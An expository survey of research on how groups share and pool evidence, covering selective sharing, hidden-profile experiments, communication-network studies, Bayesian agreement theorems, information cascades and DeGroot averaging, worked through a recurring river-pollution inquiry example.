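Bowen and colleagues prove a more general version. Their listeners take some account of a friend's silence, but too little, because they underestimate how often friends receive evidence. Even a slight underestimate can make them certain of a falsehood if the evidence is weak enough and more of their selective friends favour one side than the other. Two people whose selective friends mostly favour opposite sides can then become certain of opposite things, even though both receive unlimited unbiased evidence of their own.

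People do seem to make this mistake. Pogorelskiy and Shum's *News We Like to Share* (2019) reports laboratory experiments on voting in which participants shared evidence more often when it favoured their candidate. Those who received the evidence didn't allow for this selection.

Knowing that people pass on only their strongest evidence would help the river committee less than it helps the listeners in Bowen and colleagues' model, because the committee has a fixed amount of evidence while the listeners receive new evidence forever. If C knows that the others send only their best points, C can guess that they are holding something back and be less confident, but C still won't know about the dead fish upstream.

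### Is it reasonable to share selectively?

Assaad and Hahn argue that it is often reasonable to pass on only the strongest evidence. People cannot tell every neighbour everything they know about a complicated subject, and explaining and understanding an argument both take time and effort. Someone who chooses the item they think most likely to lead others to the truth is trying to help. On this view, reasonable people can come to disagree without bias or bad faith. Bayes' rule does not settle what people should tell others, because it covers only how they should change their beliefs. Assaad and colleagues acknowledge that their communication rules have no clear normative basis.

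Sharing without any selection also has drawbacks. Hahn, Assaad and Schöppl, in *Flooding the Zone*, gave ten people ten useful items of evidence and between 0 and 90 irrelevant ones, and let them share at random. The time until everyone had all the useful items rose in proportion to the number of irrelevant ones, and it rose more steeply in larger groups. When Hahn and colleagues stopped the discussion after 50 steps, groups with more irrelevant items were less accurate. They expect more selective sharing to reduce the damage, but point out that people can select only from the evidence they have, so a person's best item may be far from the best in the group.

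Because talking takes effort, people have reason to send one item at a time, and perhaps to send strong items first. The strongest-item rule also restricts people to evidence for their own side and has them repeat themselves when they could send something new. Neither restriction reduces the effort per message. The ring of five shows what happens if people drop one or both restrictions but still send one item per round, always the strongest they are allowed to send.

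| | May repeat an item | Never repeats an item |
|---|---|---|
| **Only items for own side** | All five lean toward guilt | All five lean toward guilt |
| **Items for either side** | All five lean toward guilt | All five at −0.5 after four rounds |

Dropping only one restriction doesn't help. People who never repeat themselves but argue only for their own side soon run out of things to say, because the solvent report is the only item for guilt. People who can send items for either side but can also repeat themselves keep sending the solvent report, because it is stronger than anything else they know. When people can send items for either side and never repeat themselves, they eventually send the weaker items too, and everyone reaches the full-evidence belief.

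This takes 20 announcements, whereas the strongest-item rule produces nothing new after the first ten. If the inquiry had to stop after two rounds, only E would have reached the right answer under the better rule, and the vote would still be four to one for guilt. Selective sharing is therefore easier to justify when time is very short or most of the material is irrelevant. A committee with an afternoon to discuss five items has little reason to leave any out.

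## How human groups handle evidence that only some members hold

Real groups around a table often fail to pool all their evidence, even when nobody has a reason to hide anything, whereas the simulated groups can do it in a single round if everyone speaks. Psychologists have studied this failure since the 1980s with *hidden profiles*, in which the experimenter divides the facts about a choice so that each member's own facts make the best option look inferior. An older line of experiments restricts who can send messages to whom. In both kinds of experiment, people exchange facts or reasons, while in some others they see only each other's guesses.

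### Hidden profiles

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) explains the idea with an example in which three people must choose between two options, here called Alpha and Beta. There are eleven equally convincing facts, of which facts 1 to 7 favour Alpha and facts 8 to 11 favour Beta.

| Member | Facts for Alpha | Facts for Beta | Leans toward |
|---|---|---|---|
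| X | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | Beta |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | Beta |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | Beta |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 8 to 11 | Alpha |

Each member knows three facts for Alpha and four for Beta, but together they know seven for Alpha and the same four for Beta. Everyone therefore starts out favoring Beta, and the group can find out that Alpha is better only by talking. In the river inquiry, by contrast, most members started on the side that the full evidence supports, and talking misled them.

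Stasser and Titus asked 228 students, in groups of four, to agree on the best of three invented candidates for student president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. The best candidate had eight points in his favour and four against, while each of the others had four for and four against. The remaining facts were neutral.

In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read all four points against the best candidate but only two of the eight in his favour, and these two were different for each member. In some of these groups, the descriptions made the same rival look good to everyone. In the rest, two members read descriptions that favoured one rival, and the other two read descriptions that favoured the other. The students knew that others might have information they lacked. They had to hand back the descriptions before the discussion and rely on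 memory.

| Facts | Groups that decided | Members for the best candidate before talking | After talking | Groups that chose him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 18 | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Divided, one rival favoured | 21 | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Divided, two rivals favoured | 17 | 21% | 17% | 12% |

When the facts were divided among members, discussion slightly reduced support for the best candidate. Groups that started out split between two rivals did no better, although Stasser and Titus had expected them to exchange more facts and so choose better. Of the 56 groups that reached a decision, 52 chose a candidate who had started with at least as many supporters as any other. Only seven of the groups with divided facts chose the best candidate, and all seven had started with at least two members who preferred him.

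"Best" in this experiment means best supported by the facts the group had. The experiment therefore measures how well groups' answers agree with their full evidence, and cannot show how often such groups would be right about a question of fact.

### Why shared facts dominate

Stasser and Titus explain the result by two biases in what people mention. First, a fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up because more people might remember it. Second, people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. The second bias resembles the strongest-item rule, but the first would arise even if people chose what to say at random.

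Suppose that each of the three members above mentions each fact they know with a probability of 0.3. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all three know comes up unless all three leave it out, so its probability is:

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

Before the discussion, X lacks four facts, all of which favour Alpha. Hearing one of them would produce a tie, and hearing at least two would make X prefer Alpha. If X has a 0.3 probability of hearing each fact, X ends up preferring Alpha 35% of the time. If members are only half as likely to mention facts against their current preference, that probability drops to 0.15, and X ends up preferring Alpha only 11% of the time.

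The imbalance is worse in larger groups. In a group of twelve, a fact known to everyone would come up almost 99% of the time, while a fact known to one person would still come up 30% of the time. That chance would be even lower if the twelve had only as much time to talk as the group of three.

In the groups with divided facts, students remembered more of the winning candidate's good points after the discussion than before it, although most of them had read those points beforehand. Repetition seems to have made the familiar facts more prominent in their minds, with an effect similar to counting them twice. A Bayesian reasoner with perfect memory would learn nothing from hearing a familiar fact again.

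The pattern has held up well. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, covering 65 hidden-profile studies and 3,189 groups, found that groups mentioned far more of the shared facts than of the unshared ones, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the facts.

The meta-analysis also compared two measures of how well a group had exchanged its facts: the proportion of all unshared facts that came up at least once, and the proportion of the discussion that was about unshared facts. Both were correlated with better decisions, the first more strongly. This suggests that the main harm in going over familiar facts is that it uses up time. Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998) found something similar when groups of three had to work out which of two professors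 someone had nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Mentioning a fact may not help the group if the other members don't take it seriously. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore treats discussing information and processing it as separate steps. At each step, a group can do too little or favour one side.

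We cannot learn from these experiments how often real committees face a hidden profile, since the experimenters create one on purpose. We can also learn little from them about large networks. Everyone in these small groups could hear everyone else, so one mention of a fact reached the whole group. In a sparse network, someone has to repeat the fact at every step, and at first only one or two people know it. If each person on a chain passed it on with a probability of 0.3, it would cross three links less than 3% of the time.

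### Who collects the evidence

In the first experiments on network shape, groups needed every member's information, so members did not have to decide what was worth mentioning. The psychologist Alex Bavelas and his student Harold Leavitt began these experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1940s. *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949), the thesis behind a well-known 1951 article, describes 20 groups of five students.

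Each of the five students had a card with five of six possible symbols. A different symbol was missing from each card, so only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and every student had to find out which it was. The students sat around a table with partitions between them and passed written messages through slots. By blocking some of the slots, Leavitt created four networks: a ring (which he called a "circle"), a star (which he called a "wheel"), a chain, and a Y, which is a chain with a fork at one end. Five groups used each network, and each group solved 15 problems.

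In any connected network, *n* people need at least 2(*n* − 1) messages: *n* − 1 to bring all the information to one person and another *n* − 1 to send out the answer. Five people therefore need at least eight. Leavitt also calculated that a well-organised ring of five could finish in three steps, the fewest possible for any group that size, if it used 14 messages.

| Average per group | Ring | Chain | Y | Star |
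|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution, seconds | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages for a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in the last eight problems | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Members' enjoyment of their job, out of 100 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

The star reached the theoretical minimum of eight messages. The ring could in theory have been the fastest, but in practice it was much slower than its theoretical best. On the last problem, the star groups that answered correctly took between 21 and 46 seconds, and the ring groups took between 50 and 96. Leavitt was cautious about the differences in speed because writing and passing the messages took up most of the time.

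The star's advantage came from organisation. By the fourth or fifth problem, its outer members were sending their information to the member at the centre, who worked out the answer and sent it back. The ring's members never settled on a procedure and reported that they just kept sending messages until they had an answer. However, they enjoyed themselves more, while the star's outer members had little to do but wait.

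The experiment used only five people, so it could hardly test how far evidence has to travel, because the ring's paths become much longer than the star's only in larger groups. A larger star would also put more work on its centre. If each message takes ten seconds to read or write, the centre of a five-person star needs 80 seconds per problem. With 50 people, it would need over 16 minutes.

### Harder tasks

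*The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955) calls this design a prototype of situations in government and business in which people assemble information, make a decision and issue orders. But the symbol problem requires no judgement. Anyone who knows which symbol is missing from each card knows the answer for certain, without having to decide how much weight to give each card.

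In one of Leavitt's star groups, the central member mistook the information he received for answers and passed it on to everyone as answers, an early sign of what can go wrong on other tasks. Largely because of this group, the star groups averaged 9.8 errors over all 15 problems, while the median star group made only four.

According to *Shared language in the team network-performance association* (Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt, 2023), the psychologist Marvin Shaw reviewed 36 experiments in 1964 and found that networks with a strong centre did better on simple tasks, such as identifying symbols, while networks without one did better on mathematical problems and discussion questions. In one of the early MIT experiments, group members had to identify marbles with mixed colours, which were hard to describe. They first had to agree on what to call the marbles, and groups without a strong centre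 were more likely to manage this.

The reversal may not last once a group has had time to organise itself. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) cites a 1960 study by Mulder in which networks with a centre did better even on difficult problems, after they had developed a central procedure for making decisions. Mulder's result is compatible with Shaw's review if a centre helps only when the person in it has learned how to do the job.

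Reagans and colleagues studied this learning directly by having 77 teams solve 15 problems like Leavitt's, but with abstract figures that people might call a "bunny" or a "graduate". Teams with a strong centre took longer to agree on names for the figures, but their names did more to improve their accuracy. Reagans and colleagues suggest that in a well-connected team everyone quickly adopts the first plausible name, even if it fits several figures. The best teams' networks combined features of centralised and well-connected networks. Before they could fully pool their evidence, all these teams had to learn how to pass on an item without changing its meaning.

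Groups also need "transactive memory", or shared knowledge of what each member knows. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (2018) reports an experiment with 109 groups of four, in either a complete network or a star. Complete networks developed more transactive memory, and performed better, if their membership stayed the same than if a member was replaced. A complete network gives people a direct link to whoever has the missing fact, but this is of little use if they don't know whom to ask.

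### Finding facts and forming theories

Shore and colleagues used larger groups and a task in which people had to interpret their evidence. Each group of 16 had 25 minutes to work out who was planning a terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when it would take place. Everyone started with two clues and could search a database of about 70 to 80 clues once a minute. They could send clues to their neighbours, with comments, and look at their neighbours' current answers. They earned money for every minute they had a correct answer entered, but never learned during the task whether an answer was correct.

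The experiment compared four networks. The first linked four cliques of four people in a circle. The second arranged four cliques in a hierarchy. The third was a small-world network, made by replacing some links in the circle of cliques with shortcuts, and the fourth was a ring. The results cover 51 runs with 352 people, many of whom took part more than once. The figures below are Shore and colleagues' estimates for first-time players with one of the three sets of clues.

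| Network | Average number of neighbours | Clustering | Times each discovered fact was found | Different answers entered | Group earnings, cents per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of cliques | 3.5 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 35 | 392 |
| Hierarchy | 3.4 | 0.73 | 4.1 | 36 | 366 |
| Small-world | 3.6 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 41 | 356 |
| Ring | 2.0 | 0 | 4.8 | 41 | 326 |

The fairest test of clustering compares the circle of cliques with the small-world network, because their members had almost the same number of neighbours. In the small-world network, any two people were at most three links apart instead of five, yet members earned about 9% less. They duplicated more of each other's searches. In a clique, people know what their neighbours have already found and can look for something else.

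Clustering had the opposite effect on theories. The two networks made of cliques produced about six fewer different answers per run. People whose neighbours knew each other copied more answers, and the answers they copied were more likely to be wrong. The circle of cliques still earned the most, but a narrower range of theories could hurt a group on a problem where the first plausible answer is wrong.

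All four networks appear to have discovered about 66 different facts, based on dividing the estimated number of finds by the number of times each fact was found. Clustering thus seems to have reduced duplicated effort without bringing more evidence into the group. Practice also affected earnings more than the network did. Groups on their third run earned 183 cents per minute more than beginners, while the largest gap between networks was 66 cents.

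The difference in earnings between the circle of cliques and the small-world network was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and it might not carry over to much larger groups. In a circle of 25 four-person cliques, a clue might have to pass through a dozen cliques to reach the other side, which would be hard to do in 25 minutes. Shortcuts would then save far more time than they did with 16 people.

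A later experiment tested what happens when the first plausible answer is wrong. Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019), in *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, gave 1,620 people a murder mystery in which the early clues pointed to an innocent suspect. Clues to the real murderer became available only later in the 15-minute session. Across seven networks, groups with a strong centre were better at changing their minds. People at the edge had little influence on each other, so some of them could drop the popular theory, and people at the centre could then spread the better one. This worked only if messages could travel in both directions, because people at the centre who could send but not receive messages could not learn from those at the edge.

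### Passing on evidence in words

In a hidden-profile experiment, each piece of evidence is a separate fact that people can repeat to others. Evidence can also consist of many small observations, which people have to summarise. In *Distributed statistical inference in social interaction networks* (2024), Zubak, Dronavalli and colleagues asked groups of four to estimate the shares of rabbits and squirrels in an imaginary wildlife population. The true share of rabbits was either 30% or 70%. Each person privately saw between zero and nine animals, then met each of the other three members three times over nine rounds.

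In the first experiment, with 36 groups, partners had 30 seconds per round to write to each other without seeing what the other was writing. They then read each other's messages and each gave a new estimate, but could not reply before moving on to a different partner. The estimates became more accurate over the nine rounds, and participants whose own samples had been least typical corrected their estimates the most.

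A second experiment, with 105 groups, compared one-way written messages with two other ways of communicating. In one, partners chatted back and forth. In the other, they only set a slider, and the program sent their partner a message like "I think the population is 73% rabbits". Estimates improved in all three conditions, but errors were smallest with one-way written messages and largest with sliders.

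Live chat surprisingly did worse than one-way messages, and Zubak and colleagues can only guess why. The larger number of messages in chat may have been harder to keep track of. The one-way groups also came from a separate experiment, so chance differences between the two sets of participants may have contributed. The comparison between chat and sliders doesn't have this problem because both were tested in the second experiment.

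Some error remained after nine rounds. Zubak and colleagues suggest that people may have counted the same evidence twice when they met a partner again, perhaps without realising that it was the same person. Double counting could happen more easily in a larger network, where the same observations could also arrive through different people. The experiment cannot show how much more easily, or which networks would be most affected, because everyone in a group met everyone else equally often and the shape of the network never varied.

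Words have an advantage over the slider because people can use them to say how much they have seen. Suppose one person saw six rabbits among nine animals and another saw one rabbit among three. If they report only percentages, 67% and 33%, a listener can't tell that the first person saw three times as many animals, and a listener who averages the two gets 50%. If they report the counts, the listener can add them up and get seven rabbits out of twelve animals, or 58%.

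## What ideal reasoners can learn from other people's conclusions

People often pass on a conclusion without the evidence for it, as when a doctor gives a diagnosis or a juror announces a vote. A conclusion is quicker to share than the evidence, and a listener who knows how the speaker reasons can infer from it what the speaker probably saw. Economists and mathematicians have proved theorems about how much ideal Bayesian reasoners could learn this way.

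### Reaching agreement

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian reasoners cannot agree to disagree if they start with the same prior beliefs and their current beliefs are *common knowledge*. This means that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Their current beliefs must then be equal, even if they rest on different evidence.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed how two people can reach this point by talking. They take turns announcing how probable they think the hypothesis is, and each revises their belief after hearing the other. If there are finitely many possibilities, they agree after finitely many steps.

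For example, someone draws a ticket from a box of nine, numbered 1 to 9, and the question is whether the number is either 3 or 4. Ann learns only which range the number is in: 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The ticket is number 1.

| Announcement | What it rules out | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|---|
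| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, because she would have said 0 | 1–6 |
| Ben: 1/2 | 5 and 6, because he would have said 0 | 1–4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4, because she would now be certain | 1–3 |
| Ben: 1/3 | Nothing more | 1–3 |

Ann gives the same answer twice, but Ben learns something only from the second. Her first answer rules out only numbers he had already excluded. Her second rules out 4, which lowers his probability from 1/2 to 1/3. They both end at 1/3, the probability they would reach by pooling all their evidence.

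The example shows why the process must end in agreement. Each announcement either shortens the public list of possible numbers or leaves it unchanged, and a finite list can't get shorter forever. Once the list stops changing, Ann would announce the same probability whichever remaining number was on the ticket, so her probability must equal the probability given the whole list. The same is true of Ben, so their probabilities are equal.

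An outsider can't tell from a transcript how far the process has got. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, prove that any finite sequence of announcements could come from two perfectly rational people, unless one person is completely certain and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, two people both say 1/4, say it again, and then both jump to 3/4. They do agree at first, but each repetition still rules out some possibilities.

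### Agreeing without pooling the evidence

Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin, see only their own, and want to know whether the coins match. Whatever each of them sees, the probability of a match is 50%. They could both announce 50% forever without learning anything, because each would have announced the same number if their own coin had landed the other way. They agree, as Aumann's theorem requires, but if Ann said "mine was heads", Ben would know whether the coins match, and Ann would learn the answer from his next announcement.

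Each coin has a weight of zero by itself, but the two together settle the question. The weights can't simply be added because the coins are not independent given the truth. If they match, for example, Ann's coin determines Ben's. Real evidence can have this structure too. If one member of the river inquiry knows when the solvent entered the water and another knows when the factory was running, neither fact may mean much until somebody combines them.

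Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ann thinks a match is 51% likely after seeing heads and 49% likely after seeing tails, so her announcement reveals what she saw. In the paper's model, slight irregularities like this are almost always present, and the first exchange then reveals everything. However, this requires exact announcements. If the coins landed heads 50.1% of the time and people rounded to whole percentages, both would say 50% whatever they saw.

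Agreement does guarantee a minimum of accuracy. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that once two Bayesians agree, they predict at least as well as the best weighted sum of their combined data, whatever their shared prior. This guarantee doesn't help with the two coins, because no weighted sum of the tosses predicts a match better than always guessing 50%.

People who share only their conclusions may also be unable to tell whether they have seen the same evidence. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong describes a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, with either side equally likely to be the favoured one. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two tosses, chosen separately at random, and both see heads. Each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces this, Benjamin's belief rises to 94%. It would rise to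 about 99% if he knew that she had seen the other toss, and stay at 90% if he knew that she had seen the same one. If they also said which toss they had seen, they could reach the belief that their combined evidence supports, but from the announcements alone they can only average over the two cases.

### When conclusions are enough

Other people's conclusions are as useful as their evidence if the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth and people announce their exact beliefs. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (2022) reports that earlier work established that, under these conditions, Bayesians on a connected network reach the belief they would hold if they had seen all the evidence.

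The river inquiry meets the first condition. Around one table, A announces a belief of 0.95, the others convert it to log-odds of +3.0, and everyone does the same with the other four announcements. After one round, all five arrive at 0.38 without describing any of their evidence, such as the solvent or the fish.

In the ring, people need to subtract as well as add. After the first round, A has a total of +1.4 from E's, A's and B's items. In the second round, B announces 0.79, or +1.3. A knows this total includes A's own +3.0 and B's −0.9, so the remaining −0.8 must have come from C. In the same way, A works out D's −1.1 from E's announcement and reaches −0.5, the total for all five. The ring takes two rounds, as it did when people forwarded the evidence itself.

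If A instead treated the second announcements as fresh evidence, A would add +1.3 and +1.2 to +1.4 and be 98% sure that the factory is guilty. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency* analyses a similar mistake in two people, or two AI language models, who are estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each keeps sending the other tosses simulated from their current belief, and each mistakes the ones they receive for real tosses. They end up completely certain of the same figure, which depends on chance and is almost surely not the one their real evidence supports.

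### Yes or no

People often announce only which answer they think more likely. In the river inquiry, A would say "guilty" and the other four would say "innocent". If the members don't know how strong each other's evidence is and assume that every item has the average weight, 1.3, they get a total of −3.9 and put the probability of guilt at 0.02. Their verdict matches the full evidence, but they are far too sure of it. If A's report had a weight of +4.0, the full evidence would favour guilt, but the first round of votes would be the same.

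Further rounds of voting can recover some of the information that the first votes leave out. Someone who still says "guilty" after hearing four people say "innocent" must have strong evidence, and ideal listeners would take that into account. Even so, Bayesians who announce only yes or no generally end up agreeing without reaching the belief that their combined evidence supports.

Ideal reasoners would do better if they sometimes gave the answer they think less likely. Psychologists have found that people often "probability match", so that someone who is 70% sure says yes about 70% of the time. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency* proves that Bayesians on any connected network eventually reach the belief they would hold if they saw all the evidence, provided they answer this way, know that the others do too, and start with evidence that is independent given the truth. Over many rounds,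 each person's share of yes answers reveals how confident they are, whereas someone who always gives the likelier answer says the same thing at 51% confidence as at 99%.

### Information cascades

Much more can go wrong if people speak only once, in turn. Suppose a bag contains either two-thirds red marbles or two-thirds blue ones, with equal probability. Each person draws a marble, looks at it in private, puts it back and announces which colour they think is more common. Everyone hears all earlier announcements, and people whose evidence is evenly balanced go by their own draw.

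Say the bag is mostly blue, but the first two people both draw red.

1. The first person has one red draw and announces red.
2. The second person can tell that the first drew red, has also drawn red, and announces red.
3. The third person draws blue. That makes two reds against one blue, so the third person announces red too, as they would have done after drawing red.
4. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third announcement. They face the same two red draws, and announce red whatever they draw themselves.

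Everyone after that is in the same position. In this situation, called an *information cascade*, each person is right to follow the others, but announcements from the third person on add no evidence.

The first two people are both wrong in 1/9 of cases and both right in 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 their announcements cancel out and the third person starts afresh. A wrong cascade therefore eventually forms with a probability of:

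(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

A hundred people or a million would still be wrong 20% of the time. If 101 people instead showed each other their marbles and went with the majority colour, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

The result holds only if there is a limit to how strong anyone's evidence can be. Zollman notes that if somebody might draw evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier announcements, the group eventually gets it right. In the experiments Zollman reviews, groups largely waste information as the theory predicts, but individuals depart from the theory. Some follow their own evidence when they should follow the crowd, which gives useful information to those who come after them. People also give weight to the later announcements in a cascade, which they should ignore, and this makes the cascade worse.

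### Large networks of people who keep talking

Cascades need not be permanent if people can speak more than once and hear from those who heard them. In *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012) study Bayesians who each get one piece of evidence and then, in each round, tell their neighbours which of two answers they think more likely. The pieces of evidence are independent given the truth and equally informative on average. Their strength varies continuously, so exact ties don't occur. The network is connected, and every link works both ways.

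Under these conditions, the probability that everyone settles on the truth approaches 1 as the group grows. This holds for any sequence of such networks, whether rings, stars or complete networks, even if nobody's evidence can be very strong.

The proof covers two kinds of network. If someone has many neighbours, that person hears many independent opinions in the first round and is almost certainly right from then on. Since everyone eventually agrees, everyone ends up right. If nobody has many neighbours, a large network must contain people who are very far apart. They nearly settle on their answers before any information can travel between them, yet their answers agree. Without contact, they could agree so reliably only if something else determined both answers, and the truth is the only thing that could do so.

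Two-way links are essential for a large group to reach the truth reliably. Mossel and colleagues describe a "royal family" of five people who all observe each other. Every member of the public observes all five royals and their own next-door neighbours, but only one royal observes one member of the public. If each royal's first opinion is right 60% of the time, all five start out wrong in about 1% of cases. When evidence is weak, the public then follows them, and a larger public doesn't reduce that 1%. The harm arises because everyone observes the royals, who observe almost nobody outside the family. The central member of a star network is just as visible, but hears everyone's first opinion before giving a second.

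The theorem also assumes that people give their honest best guess in every round. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2012) studies people who also care about future rounds and may hide what they think to learn more later. Large groups still learn if the network is "egalitarian", meaning that nobody observes more than a fixed number of others, and anyone who is observed can get news back from the observer within a fixed number of steps.

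Without the first condition, a "mad king" can keep a group from reaching the truth even when all links work both ways. Ordinary people can talk only to the king, who also hears from a well-informed regent. The king threatens to stop sharing what he learns unless the people all give the same fixed answer at first. They comply because the regent's information is worth more to them, so their own evidence is lost. Mossel and colleagues could not establish whether the king would have reason to carry out the threat.

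These theorems describe what happens eventually in very large groups and give no figures for a committee. Other work suggests that learning can be slow. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) considers people who keep receiving their own evidence and see each other's choices but not each other's evidence. It proves a limit on how fast the slowest learner can learn, and this limit doesn't depend on the number of people, the network or their strategies. According to *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026), adding links to a network can help or hurt, even when everyone is Bayesian.

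### Who should speak first

When people speak only once, a group can avoid cascades by choosing the speaking order well. In *Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network*, Lu, Chong and colleagues (2024) assume that people hear only the neighbours who spoke before them, and look for orders in which nearly everyone in a large network gets the right answer.

One method needs a well-connected person with a fair number of neighbours who aren't linked to each other. These neighbours, the "guinea pigs", speak first and have only their own evidence to go by. The well-connected person then combines their independent opinions, and the result spreads to everyone else.

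Suppose that 100 people form a star network and each person's own evidence is right two-thirds of the time. If 20 outer members speak first, the central member has 21 independent opinions, including their own, and is wrong only 5.6% of the time. The other 79 then copy the central member. The first 20 still err a third of the time, so the average error is 11%, compared with about 20% in a complete network of the same size. If the speaking order were random, on average half of the outer members would speak before the central one. Their errors alone would keep the average error near 17% or higher, however large the star.

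Lu and colleagues find that large networks with links placed at random usually have a good order, unless they are extremely sparse or nearly complete. Networks that grow as newcomers link mostly to people who already have many links usually have one too, but neither a random order nor the order of arrival works in them.

A carefully chosen order can stop working when people's evidence gets better, as Guo, Xiong and Gao (2026) show with an example network in *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks*. One person hears four others and announces a conclusion to many intermediaries. Each intermediary also has their own evidence and hears one more independent person, and they all report to someone who passes on the verdict. If evidence is right less than about 79% of the time, an intermediary will overrule the announced conclusion when their own evidence and the independent person both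 contradict it, so independent information gets through. Above about 79%, the announced conclusion outweighs both, and the intermediaries merely repeat it.

Guo and colleagues therefore prefer networks that work when people speak in a random order. They prove that such networks can withstand the addition or removal of a limited number of people and links. Even a complete network can be made to work in a random order by adding members with only one link each, because some of them will speak early and supply independent opinions. The number of these extra members need only grow very slowly as the group grows.

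Úradník, Wang and Gao (2025) prove in *Maximizing Truth Learning in a Social Network is NP-hard* that finding the best order for a given network is NP-hard, and that even finding a nearly best order is hard. Nobody knows a method that solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

### The cost of the calculation

Members of these groups have to work out what each announcement implies. This is easy in the first round, when each announcement reflects only the speaker's own evidence. It becomes hard in later rounds, because the evidence behind different announcements overlaps and a listener has to allow for who heard what from whom.

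*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) proves that calculating the correct belief is NP-hard after only two rounds of announcements, whether people announce exact beliefs or just yes or no. Approximation doesn't help, because even telling whether the correct belief is close to 0 or close to 1 is hard.

The proof for yes-or-no announcements constructs a conversation in which an observer must solve a problem already known to be hard. Many witnesses each have evidence for or against a claim, and many intermediaries each hear two witnesses. An intermediary says yes if at least one of the two did. An observer hears every intermediary say yes and wants to know how strong the case is. That depends on how many witnesses said yes, so the observer has to work out the smallest number that could have produced all those reports. This is the "vertex cover"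 problem, which is NP-hard. The obvious method is to list every possible combination of evidence and cross out those that don't fit the reports. With 50 people and two possible pieces of evidence each, the list has about a million billion entries.

In *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018), Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues also proved that the yes-or-no version belongs to an even harder class of problems if the conversation goes on longer. They suggest that this difficulty may help explain why honest, reasonable people so often fail to reach the agreement that Aumann's theorem predicts.

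These are worst-case results. The difficult networks are specially built, and Hązła and colleagues don't claim that they are common. The calculation is manageable if each listener also hears directly from everyone whose opinion reaches them indirectly. Among connected networks with two-way links, only the complete network, where everyone hears everyone else, has this property. A committee around one table is an example. The ring of five lacks this property, but its calculation still needed only some subtraction.

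The theorems are more useful for showing how real groups can fail than for predicting that they will succeed. The examples of the coins, the cascade and the royal family show that a group can fail even if everyone reasons perfectly, so removing people's biases would not be enough to prevent such failures. The positive results show that the announcements contain enough information to find the truth, but not that real people can extract it. Mossel and colleagues present their results on strategic learning as benchmarks, not predictions.

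Experiments suggest that group size affects how people learn from others' conclusions. Zollman cites one in which people in networks of three behaved in a way largely consistent with full Bayesian reasoning. In two others, many participants followed the majority of their neighbours, especially when they knew little about the network. People who pass on labelled evidence don't need to know the network.

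## Repeated averaging and the weight of well-connected members

Working out what evidence lies behind a neighbour's opinion is often too hard. A much simpler response is to move toward the average of the opinions one hears. The statistician Morris DeGroot described this rule in 1974, and it has become the standard model of unsophisticated learning in networks. People who follow it don't need to know the network, the other members' evidence or where anyone's opinion came from. However, the rule can give some people far more influence than others over what the group ends up believing.

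### The DeGroot rule

Each person starts with an opinion in the form of a number, such as a probability or an estimate of a quantity. In every round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the latest opinions they can hear, including their own:

new opinion of *i* = sum over all *j* of (weight *i* gives to *j* × latest opinion of *j*)

A person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same in every round, although trust may change in real life. In the simplest version, people give equal weight to themselves and to each neighbour, so someone with three neighbours gives each of the four opinions a weight of 1/4.

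On a connected network, this version always brings everyone to the same opinion in the end, and that opinion is a weighted average of the first opinions. The share that a person's first opinion has in the result is that person's *influence*. It depends on who listens to them:

influence of *j* = sum over all *i* of (influence of *i* × weight *i* gives to *j*)

People are therefore influential if influential people listen to them. Google's ranking of web pages rests on a similar idea.

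In the simplest version, people divide their attention equally among themselves and their neighbours, and a person's influence is proportional to their number of neighbours plus one. To check this, suppose that everyone with *d* neighbours has *d* + 1 units of influence. They split these units equally among themselves and their neighbours, so each person gets one. Someone with *d* neighbours therefore receives one unit from each neighbour and one from themselves, which adds up to the *d* + 1 units we assumed they had.

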